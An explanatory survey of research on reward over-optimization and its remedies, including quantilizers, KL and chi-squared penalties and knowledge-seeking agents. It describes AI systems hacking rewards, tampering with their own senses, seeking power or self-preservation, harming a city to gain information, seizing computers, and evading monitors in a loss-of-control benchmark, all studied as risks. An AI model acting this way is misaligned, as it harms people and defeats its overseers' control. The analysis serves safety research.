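In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization in language models. They used reward models, which are networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgments were too expensive for the experiment, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons and used them as proxies.

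The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In both cases the true reward rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

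best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much true reward the first steps of optimization add, and β how quickly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the loss of true reward. A language model five times larger gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

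The fall needs an explanation, because independent errors of the usual bell-curve kind can't produce it. If the proxy is the true reward plus such an error, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals

variance of true reward ÷ (variance of true reward + variance of error)

This share is one half in the example of the 1,000 plans. It makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy suggests, but the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to favor length, and a model optimized against it keeps adding words long after they stop helping.

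In the reinforcement-learning runs, penalizing KL distance from a reference policy did not raise the true reward at any given distance, which weakens the case for such a penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

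Later work found the same pattern in some newer methods, which train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the quality of answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

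How far to optimize also depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K the KL divergence the policy may use, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of answers relevant to a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data say nothing about the quality of the rest. At best, then, the agent can pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of N bell-curve draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

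With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the part of the ceiling that depends on the data only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The useful KL divergence rises from about 7 to 13. Moving the policy beyond that divergence brings no benefit in this model and risks over-optimization. A designer with 500 times as much data should therefore loosen the restraint on the agent somewhat, but not remove it.

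Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable true reward depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, while M itself explained only 57.1%. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train new policies.

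### Quantilizers and the 1/q bound

Best-of-n sampling resembles the quantilizer, an older proposal that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions in its reference policy by proxy reward, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random. It imitates the reference policy when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer restricted to things people might do as q approaches 0.

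The appeal is a guarantee that requires no knowledge of what the proxy leaves out. When the quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q, it must scale up the remaining probabilities by 1/q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

P_q(a) ≤ P_ref(a) ÷ q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does beyond anything the proxy measures, with h(a) never below zero. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

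expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference policy

Suppose careful employees make a mistake costing $50 million once in a million tasks, for an expected harm of $50 per task. A quantilizer with q = 10% can do at most $500 of expected harm per task, and one with q = 1% at most $5,000. It reaches these limits only if the mistake scores in the top q of actions on the proxy. If the mistake scores highest, a maximizer makes it every time.

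The bound requires randomness, because an agent that always picks an action people would take once in a million times has made that action a million times more likely. The quantilizer also earns the most proxy reward of any method that obeys the limit, under which no action may be more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilization gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one.

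Best-of-n sampling obeys the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because the agent can only choose an action that appears among the n draws. The true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments still fell at large n. The bound limits harm relative to the reference policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than that policy.

As with a KL penalty, the limit is useful only if the reference policy is safe, and it must be very safe because a quantilizer with q = 1% can multiply any hidden harm by 100. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disastrous plan takes ten steps, each of which people would take 1% of the time, so that they would complete it by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, and the proxy favors each step, it will certainly carry out the plan. Quantilizing once over whole plans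 limits the increase in risk to a factor of 100 again, but designers then need a reference policy for whole plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can understate the true reward. Without such a limit, large hidden benefits in some human actions could offset large hidden harms in others, making the average look harmless. A quantilizer might then select only the harmful actions. In that case, pure imitation gives the best guarantee.

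Carey's experiments had mixed results. Quantilizers learned from human play in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop but earned points for leaning forward, and a maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers got more true reward than maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only on the hopping task, with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recordings, which may explain part of the gap between theory and practice. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something ready to build.

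### When a few situations give false rewards

Quantilizers can also help when no human reference policy is available, provided that false rewards are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among situations, called states, and sees a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In corrupted states, the reward it sees is wrong. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

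An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets per step than an agent that knows which rewards are real. If any state may be corrupted in any way, every agent can have high regret, because the rewards it sees carry no information. The positive result assumes that only a small share x of the states is corrupted, and that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there for any length of time. It also assumes that good states are common, with at least half having a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 10% having 0.9 or more, and so on for every threshold.

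The quantilizing agent visits every state and then makes a single random choice among those whose observed reward is at least δ. It goes there and stays. Since good states are common, it has at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states to choose from. Even if every corrupted state is among them and has a true reward of 0, the chance of picking one is at most x ÷ (1 − δ). Its average true reward is therefore at least

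δ × (1 − x ÷ (1 − δ))

Raising the threshold leaves better states but fewer of them, so corrupted states make up a larger share. The best compromise is a threshold of δ = 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of states that are corrupted. This guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √x)². With 0.1% of states corrupted, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. The bound on regret rises to 0.19 with 1% corrupted and to about 0.53 with 10%.

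Under the same assumptions, a maximizer can have a regret close to 1, the worst possible. Two corrupted states out of 2,000 are enough, because the worst case puts a false reward where the agent will go. An agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly, since it cannot tell which evidence is false. Random choice helps because the corrupted states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random.

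The kind of randomness matters, as their Example 24 shows. Suppose an agent has 1,000 buttons. One leads to honest work, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.99. The other 999 lead to the same corrupted state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. An epsilon-greedy agent prefers the 999 buttons, and its random picks almost always land on one of them too. A softmax agent rates each of the 999 slightly higher than the honest button, so it spends at least about 99.9% of its time in the corrupted state, whatever its temperature. The quantilizing agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the buttons, so it does honest work half the time.

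A simulation on a grid of 25 tiles shows the same difference. One tile gave a false reward of 1, between one and four goal tiles gave a real 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Averages over 100 runs of a million steps were:

| Agent | True reward, one goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
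| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With a single goal tile and a high threshold, the quantilizing agent did hardly better than softmax, because there were too few good tiles to make the bad one an unlikely choice. Its results also varied widely between runs because it commits to one random choice, which may turn out very well or very badly. A good average therefore doesn't guarantee a good result when the agent is deployed only once.

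The theorem also makes demanding assumptions. The agent has to visit every state before it chooses, and it must always be able to leave a state it has entered. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to agents that can't stay in one place, but they call that version unsuitable for practical use, and its bound is often weak. In the racing game where a boat circled for power-ups, they think quantilizing might have worked, since circling scored only about 20% more than winning the race. A quantilizing agent could have lowered its threshold by that much and chosen among many legitimate ways to win.

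### What an entropy bonus protects against

Softmax choice fails with the 1,000 buttons, but there is a theorem in its favor. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that training with an entropy bonus is equivalent to preparing for the worst case within a certain set of altered rewards. Imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then changes the reward r(a) of each action to a new value s(a). For a single choice and an entropy weight of 1, the adversary must obey a budget ε:

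ln Σ exp(r(a) − s(a)) ≤ ε

The adversary does the most damage by cutting the rewards of the actions the agent takes most often. After the worst allowed change, the agent's average reward is

average original reward + entropy − ε

The adversary's budget ε for cutting rewards is the same for every policy, so the policy with the best worst-case result is the one that maximizes average reward plus entropy. An agent that spreads its choices is harder to hurt because the adversary can't concentrate the cuts on one frequently chosen action.

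Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 2 and 1. The smallest budget that allows the original rewards is ln 2, or about 0.69. With this budget, the adversary can reduce a greedy agent's reward from 2 to 1.31. An agent using softmax at temperature 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and the adversary can't reduce its average reward below 1.62. So the entropy bonus protects against some errors in the reward.

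However, no single reward can fall by more than ε, which here is 0.69. If one action is disastrous, with a true reward of −100, the budget has to exceed 100 to cover it, and the guaranteed average then falls to nearly −100. A larger entropy weight covers larger errors but makes the agent's choices more random. At a weight of 100, the adversary can cut a reward by 69, and the agent chooses between the two actions with nearly equal probability. Eysenbach and Levine stress that a policy becomes robust only with relatively large entropy weights.

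The experiments are most convincing when the agent's surroundings change. In one task, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal. An agent trained without the entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit an obstacle that the researchers added later. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got past the obstacle. When the researchers moved the puck partway through an attempt, only the agent with the largest entropy weight could cope with big shifts.

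The test with altered rewards is less informative about reward hacking. In four simulated control tasks, the researchers gave each action the worst-case reward from their theorem, which is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability. Averaged over the agent's actions, this equals the original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the score the agent had trained on. The agent's success confirms the algebra, but a real hack need not resemble the reward this adversary chose. The theorem also concerns the finished policy, while an entropy bonus can affect which hacks an agent finds during training.

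### Random action or trusted action

The trouble with the 1,000 buttons comes from the entropy bonus's pull towards an even draw over all actions. For n actions, entropy can be written as

H = ln n − KL(policy ‖ uniform policy)

where the uniform policy is that even draw. Since ln n is fixed, an entropy bonus is the same as a reference-policy penalty whose reference is completely random action.

A better reference policy changes the outcome. Suppose people in the agent's place would press the honest button 95% of the time. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the agent's best policy also presses it about 95% of the time, compared with about 0.1% under an entropy bonus of the same weight. Both policies are random and the penalty is equally strong, so the difference comes from the information in the reference policy.

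A trusted reference helps only if its weight, β, is large enough. At β = 0.001, the slightly higher proxy reward of the other buttons outweighs the human example, and the agent presses the honest button less than 0.1% of the time. A very large β makes the agent simply imitate people, which is safe if those people are safe but gives up most of what optimization could add.

### Rare options with enormous errors

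A KL penalty with a reasonable weight can still fail if the proxy's largest errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where very large errors quickly become vanishingly rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they remain more common. It proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy.

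The KL divergence stays small when an agent has only a small chance of doing something very unusual. If the reference policy would choose an option once in a billion times, and an agent raises that chance to 1% but otherwise acts as before, the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Suppose errors in the proxy reward follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A one-in-a-billion error is then about 6, and taking it 1% of the time adds 0.06 to the average proxy reward, which is less than the penalty when β = 1. But if the chance of an error larger than z falls only as 1/z³, a one-in-a-billion error is 1,000. The agent then gains 10 for the same penalty of 0.15, though 99% of its behavior is unchanged and the other 1% may be worthless.

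Kwa and colleagues examined existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true reward. Independence is a strong condition, though. True reward fell in experiments by Gao and colleagues, so light tails alone probably don't rule out over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues also warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data and that future sources of reward may have them.

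Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a repair in *Correlated Proxies*, the paper that defines reward hacking by comparison with a baseline. They replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ (P(a) − P_ref(a))² ÷ P_ref(a)

Dividing by the reference probability makes the penalty very large for actions that the reference policy almost never takes. In the example, raising a one-in-a-billion option to 1% gives a χ² of about 100,000. The penalty uses its square root, about 316, which far exceeds the gain of 10. The divergence covers the situations an agent visits as well as its actions, because a small change in actions can lead an agent into entirely new situations.

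The repair has a proof behind it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages there. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Moving the policy by a given χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ², which gives

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²) ÷ ρ

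With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and √χ² = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If the agent needs √χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer guarantees an improvement. Designers rarely know ρ, so they usually have to tune the strength of the penalty. The bound also requires a finite variance, which the most heavy-tailed errors don't have. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than a KL penalty in several realistic settings, including the training of a chatbot.

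Other remedies change the proxy instead of restraining the policy. Aouad and colleagues cite work published between 2023 and 2025 in which pessimistic scoring or combining several reward models reduced over-optimization. Their 2026 result also makes a fixed KL limit hard to justify, because the right limit depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. But their theory assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, so it can't be used to find the right limit when tails are heavy.

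A quantilizer limits the probability of any single action more strictly than either penalty does. With q = 1%, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion action to at most one in ten million, no matter how high its proxy score is. This limit keeps rare disasters unlikely, but it also applies to brilliant plans that people would almost never think of.

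## The case for agents that seek knowledge

Quantilizers and KL penalties limit how hard an agent pursues a flawed proxy. Supporters of knowledge-seeking agents would drop the proxy and make learning the goal, so that directed exploration is the agent's whole task rather than a way to find rewards, as it is for most agents. The main attraction is that such an agent should gain nothing by faking its results, because it would learn nothing from fake ones.

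### An agent that maximizes what it learns

The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how its world works and gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν). The entropy of these probabilities is high when many hypotheses seem plausible and falls as evidence rules them out. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, defines information gain as this fall in entropy:

information gain = H(w before an observation) − H(w after it)

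The agent must choose an action before it sees the result, so it averages over the results it expects:

expected information gain = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here ξ is the agent's overall prediction, an average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probability. Each KL term measures how far one hypothesis's prediction is from that average, so the agent can expect to learn from an action only if the hypotheses disagree about its result. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that follows the policy with the highest expected information gain.

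Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a lever opens a door and that it doesn't. It can pull the lever, read a gauge that gives the right answer 80% of the time, or watch a lamp that flickers at random. All three results are as unpredictable as a coin toss, but they carry different amounts of information:

| Action | Entropy of the result | Expected information gain | Gain from a second try |
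|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Read the gauge | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Watch the lamp | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The agent pulls the lever once and moves on. It ignores the lamp because both hypotheses predict the same flicker.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that knowledge-seeking agents never have to choose between exploring and collecting rewards, because they only explore. Their designers don't have to write a reward, but they do have to choose the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, which determine what counts as knowledge. For example, if the hypotheses cover every possible phone book, the agent gains information from each number it reads, whether or not anyone needs it.

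### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what different agents would do if they could control their own senses. In their thought experiment, everything an agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to show the world as it is or anything else it chooses. The box represents real shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

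A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

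P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, it does so once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists, and perhaps sooner.

Two other agents in the paper also use the box to fool themselves. An agent with a fixed goal makes the box display the observations that count as success. An agent that scores points for correct predictions makes the box display something easy to predict, so rewarding accurate prediction is a poor substitute for rewarding learning.

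The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Suppose some of those worlds contain a delusion box, which lets the agent program what it sees. These worlds have a combined starting probability of 1/8, and the true world, which is one of them, has a probability of 1/1,024. If the agent only watches the pictures it has programmed, it can at most learn that it is in a world with a box, which gives it 3 bits of information. If it explores the world outside the box, it can bring the total to 10 bits by identifying the true world. An agent learns nothing from evidence it plants itself, because it already knows what that evidence will be. Orseau made the general point in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), saying that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

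Ring and Orseau support most of these claims with arguments rather than formal proofs. They argue that an ideal knowledge-seeker, which already knows how its world works, would not use the box "consistently", and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. A learning agent might still try the box to find out what it does.

In a second thought experiment, the world can also rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeker with a delusion box then acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because an intact program can always give itself the maximum reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a related danger, in which reinforcement learning gives an agent a reason to gain power over the source of its reward. Ring and Orseau expect the knowledge-seeker to keep exploring, but more timidly. It too has a reason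 to protect itself, since it can't learn anything after it is switched off.

The argument is weaker when the agent also has a job to do. An agent that seeks only knowledge won't file invoices or fix software, so designers would probably add an information bonus to a task reward. Suppose each step of honest work gives a task reward of 0.5 and an initial bonus of 0.7, for a total of 1.2, while the box gives a reward of 1 and no information. The agent works honestly at first, but the bonus shrinks as it learns. Once the bonus falls below 0.5, the box gives more total reward than the work does.

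In a real system, the bonus is also a number that some program computes. Ring and Orseau's argument concerns false inputs and doesn't rule out an agent tampering with that program. An agent that raised the number without learning anything would be hacking a proxy for knowledge.

### The noisy-TV problem

Orseau acknowledged to MIRI that the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent had a serious flaw because it worked properly only in deterministic worlds, where nothing happens by chance. In a world with real randomness, it could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

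That agent seeks observations with high entropy, meaning ones it can't predict. In the example with the lever, it gets 1 bit from the first pull and nothing afterwards, but it gets 1 bit from every flicker of the lamp. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that the noise distracts it from telling possible worlds apart.

A novelty bonus based on visit counts has the same weakness. Suppose the bonus is c ÷ √n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen a state. Even a black-and-white screen of 20 by 20 pixels can show 2⁴⁰⁰ pictures, so nearly every frame of static is new and the agent receives the full bonus, c, compared with c ÷ 10 for a room it has visited a hundred times.

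In theory, Orseau and colleagues' 2013 agent fixes the flaw by maximizing information gain, as in the formula above. Consider a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The first toss provides about 0.28 bits of information about the coin. After a hundred tosses, the next one provides only about 0.007 bits, even though its result may be just as hard to predict. The agent can soon learn more by exploring something else.

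Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, a research agenda for curious agents, uses a reward that is closer to practice:

reward = old model's prediction error − updated model's prediction error

Both errors are measured on the same recent observations. The agent earns nothing on average for watching pure static, because the update doesn't help predict it. It also earns nothing for watching a blank wall, because the old model already predicts it perfectly. This method rewards the same kind of learnable surprise that Schmidhuber rewarded in his early work on curiosity.

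These fixes work only if the agent can tell noise from patterns it hasn't learned yet. The idealized 2013 agent considers every computable world, which no real computer can do exactly. An agent with a limited model may give up on a difficult subject because its predictions don't improve for a while, or keep studying noise that seems to contain a pattern.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. This protects the agent's ability to explore, but not necessarily people. An experiment that poisons a river isn't a trap for an agent that can go on studying the results. The agent can also avoid only the traps it foresees, and sufficiently thorough explorers provably meet disaster eventually in some worlds.

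### Whether a curious machine would favor people

Some well-known supporters of curious AI expect it to take an interest in humanity. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said that machines smarter than people would be "super interested in us and their origins". But he expected this interest to last only until they understood life and civilization. In the long run, he said, they would care much more about other AIs and move into space, where there is far more energy.

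Schmidhuber gave the same forecast in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, comparing the machines to anyone who loses interest in things they understand. He argues that people would be safe because there would be no motive for conflict. He told The Hindu that people are smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that ants are still so numerous that together they weigh about as much as all humans.

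When Elon Musk introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, TechCentral reported that the company would try to build a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into it, and that Musk expected the result to be "pro-humanity". According to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, Musk said two days later that this was probably the safest approach because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He said that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting.

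Schmidhuber's forecast fits the mathematics of information gain better than Musk's does. The more a knowledge-seeking agent learns about a subject, the less it has left to learn, so humans would have to keep surprising the agent to hold its interest. Musk also compared only a world with humans and a world without them. A powerful agent would have other options, such as keeping a small population to study, or recording what it wanted to know about humans and using their land for telescopes.

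The more basic objection is that an agent can be interested in people without caring about them. The formula for expected information gain has no term for suffering or consent. Suppose an agent would gain 0.1 bits about how people respond to emergencies by watching a city on an ordinary day, and 1 bit by cutting off the city's power. If the agent counts only information gain, it will cut off the power.

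Human curiosity gives little reassurance. Dazed (2023) pointed out that people are very curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests and wiped out species. Shin recalled a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps the last five people alive and torments them for entertainment. The story isn't evidence about real machines, but it describes people who would be better off if a machine did not find them interesting. The frogs in Schmidhuber's example are safe only where nobody wants to drain their pond, and he himself conceded that humans had exterminated many species by accident.

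### Knowledge as a reason to gain power

Csaky, who favors building curious agents, writes that curiosity also "creates pressure for *capability expansion*". If an agent's sensors, tools, memory or computing power limit what it can learn, it may try to improve whichever limits it most.

The knowledge-seeker in Ring and Orseau's paper maximizes what it will know at some distant time, so it has an incentive to delay learning while it acquires equipment that lets it learn faster. An agent with one camera might learn 1 bit a day, or 1,000 bits in 1,000 days. If it spends the first 100 days acquiring ten cameras and learning nothing, it can collect 10 bits a day afterwards and finish with 9,000. Even if getting the cameras took 800 days, it would finish with 2,000 bits, twice as many as with one camera.

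Csaky's prediction is a hypothesis, and the agenda describes how to test it. The prediction would gain support if an agent spent part of its budget on better sensors or controls only when they improved its long-run results, and evidence would count against it if the agent never invested in them despite clear gains. The reward also subtracts penalties for observing, acting, computing and storing memories. These penalties can limit how far the agent expands, but they apply to its own use of resources, not to the harm it does to others.

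Other researchers share the worry. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) includes tests of how well AI agents explore an unfamiliar computer system, partly because knowledge seeking can be part of power-seeking. *Godseed* (Özkural, 2014) considers goals for AI that don't center on humans, such as maximizing wisdom or intelligence. It concludes that goals that look benevolent may carry significant risk, although Özkural considers it implausible that a badly programmed AI would destroy humanity.

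One alternative to an agent that seeks knowledge is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals in the world. People could use its predictions to design experiments, but it couldn't explore by itself. Its training goal would not depend on its effects on the world, so it would have no incentive to make the world easier to study, for example by collecting cameras. Bengio and colleagues still see a risk that agency could emerge during training, and they propose several safeguards.

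### Asking people what they want

A narrower proposal is to focus the agent's curiosity on the wishes of its principals, the people it works for. When an instruction is unclear, the agent can ask before it acts. Asking is a form of directed exploration, and it usually does far less harm than trying an action to find out whether anyone objects.

Suppose someone tells an agent to clear out an old project folder. The agent can delete the files or archive them. Correctly deleting or archiving them is worth 10 points. Archiving files that the owner wanted to delete is worth 6, because they still take up space, but deleting files that the owner wanted to keep costs 100. The value of asking is the 10 points that the agent can expect with a truthful answer, minus what its best guess would bring:

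| Chance the owner wants deletion | Delete | Archive | Value of asking | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −23 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.88 bits |
| 95% | 4.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 8.9 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.08 bits |

If the agent loses 1 point for interrupting the owner, it should ask in all three cases. Asking is worth most at 95%, even though the answer gives only a third as much information as at 70%. At 70%, archiving is clearly the better guess, but at 95% the two actions are close in value and the answer is likely to change what the agent does.

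A pure knowledge-seeker would rank these questions differently. It would prefer asking at 70%, and it would ask about the owner's favorite color if that were even more uncertain. The narrower proposal therefore needs an agent that wants to satisfy its principals as well as a way to learn what would satisfy them, and curiosity provides only the way to learn.

Overconfidence can also stop the agent from asking. If the agent thinks there is a 99.9% chance that the owner wants the files deleted, it values the question at only 0.11 points and deletes them without asking. If the real chance is 70%, deleting them loses 23 points on average. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how bad a wrong deletion would be. An agent that puts the loss at 5 points instead of 100 will ask less often, and curiosity about the owner's intentions won't correct that error if the agent doesn't suspect it.

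People may also misunderstand the question or approve something they would reject if they knew more. An agent rewarded for getting approval has a reason to ask leading questions, so its designers need to reward it for finding out what people want instead.

### How curious current models are

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures curiosity in 13 AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It defines curiosity as a drive to explore or seek information beyond the assigned task or authorized scope, and counts it among five "misaligned motives". The other four are self-preservation, power-seeking, favoring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety).

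The curiosity score averages two tests. The first measures how often a model asks for clarification when given 200 ambiguous requests. The second measures how often it chooses to explore unknown content in 150 multiple-choice questions where exploring is less safe. A higher score on either test counts as riskier.

The two tests measure different things, and asking about an unclear request is often the safer choice. One model might ask for clarification 60% of the time and never take the costly option to explore, while another might never ask and explore despite the cost 60% of the time. Both would score 0.30, but most designers would much prefer the first.

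Curiosity scores were generally lower than those for the other motives. Many models scored around or above 0.50 for sycophancy and for favoring AI over people. For three Qwen models, Huang and colleagues also compared versions that do and don't reason at length before answering. Reasoning raised the average score for the five motives by 18% to 33%, with the largest effect on favoring AI over people.

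The researchers multiplied the average scores for motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring to get an overall score for the risk of losing control of a model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The researchers then ran each model through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure whenever it completed a harmful action without a monitoring model noticing. The overall scores correlated strongly with the average failure rates (0.84), but this doesn't establish that curious models fail more often, because the overall score combines motives with capabilities and evasion.

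Curiosity is the assigned motive in 5 of the 20 scenarios behind these cases. In one, an agent collecting data from approved pages finds a link to private records. In another, an agent has to analyze and destroy a piece of malicious software, and it fails if it secretly keeps a copy. But in the example the researchers print, the agent's instructions tell it to save the dangerous part in a hidden folder, so an agent that does so may be following instructions rather than acting out of curiosity.

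Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce the risk by training one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on examples of good behavior. Training against all five motives cut the average failure rate from 32% to 25%. Leaving out curiosity and power-seeking, and training only against self-preservation, sycophancy and favoring AI over people, gave the same failure rate and did less damage to the model's general abilities. However, this model's curiosity was already low, and the training against all five motives went through its examples twice instead of three times. None of the experiments made a model more curious, so they don't test what would happen if designers built in a desire for knowledge.

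## The case that short time horizons make agents safer

An agent that discounts the future steeply has little reason to work toward distant rewards, as the knowledge-seeker does when it spends 100 days collecting cameras. It also has little reason to gather power, resist shutdown, carry out long deceptive schemes or do much else that worries safety researchers, because such behavior usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. Some researchers therefore propose giving agents short time horizons. Shorter horizons would not make agents more exploratory. In the Horizon Task experiment, the more impatient students showed, if anything, less directed exploration.

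### A resource grab and a distant harm

Suppose an agent can take over a company's computers. The grab costs 1 per step for ten steps, because the agent neglects its work in the meantime, and then pays 100. At a discount factor of γ, the grab is worth

100γ¹⁰ − (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

The table also shows how heavily a harm of 100 counts if it occurs twenty steps from now:

| Discount factor | Cost of the grab | Value of its payoff | Weight of the distant harm |
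|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 90 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The agent keeps working if its discount factor is below about 0.71, as at 0.5, and takes over the computers if it is higher. At 0.9, the agent gains far more from the takeover than it loses.

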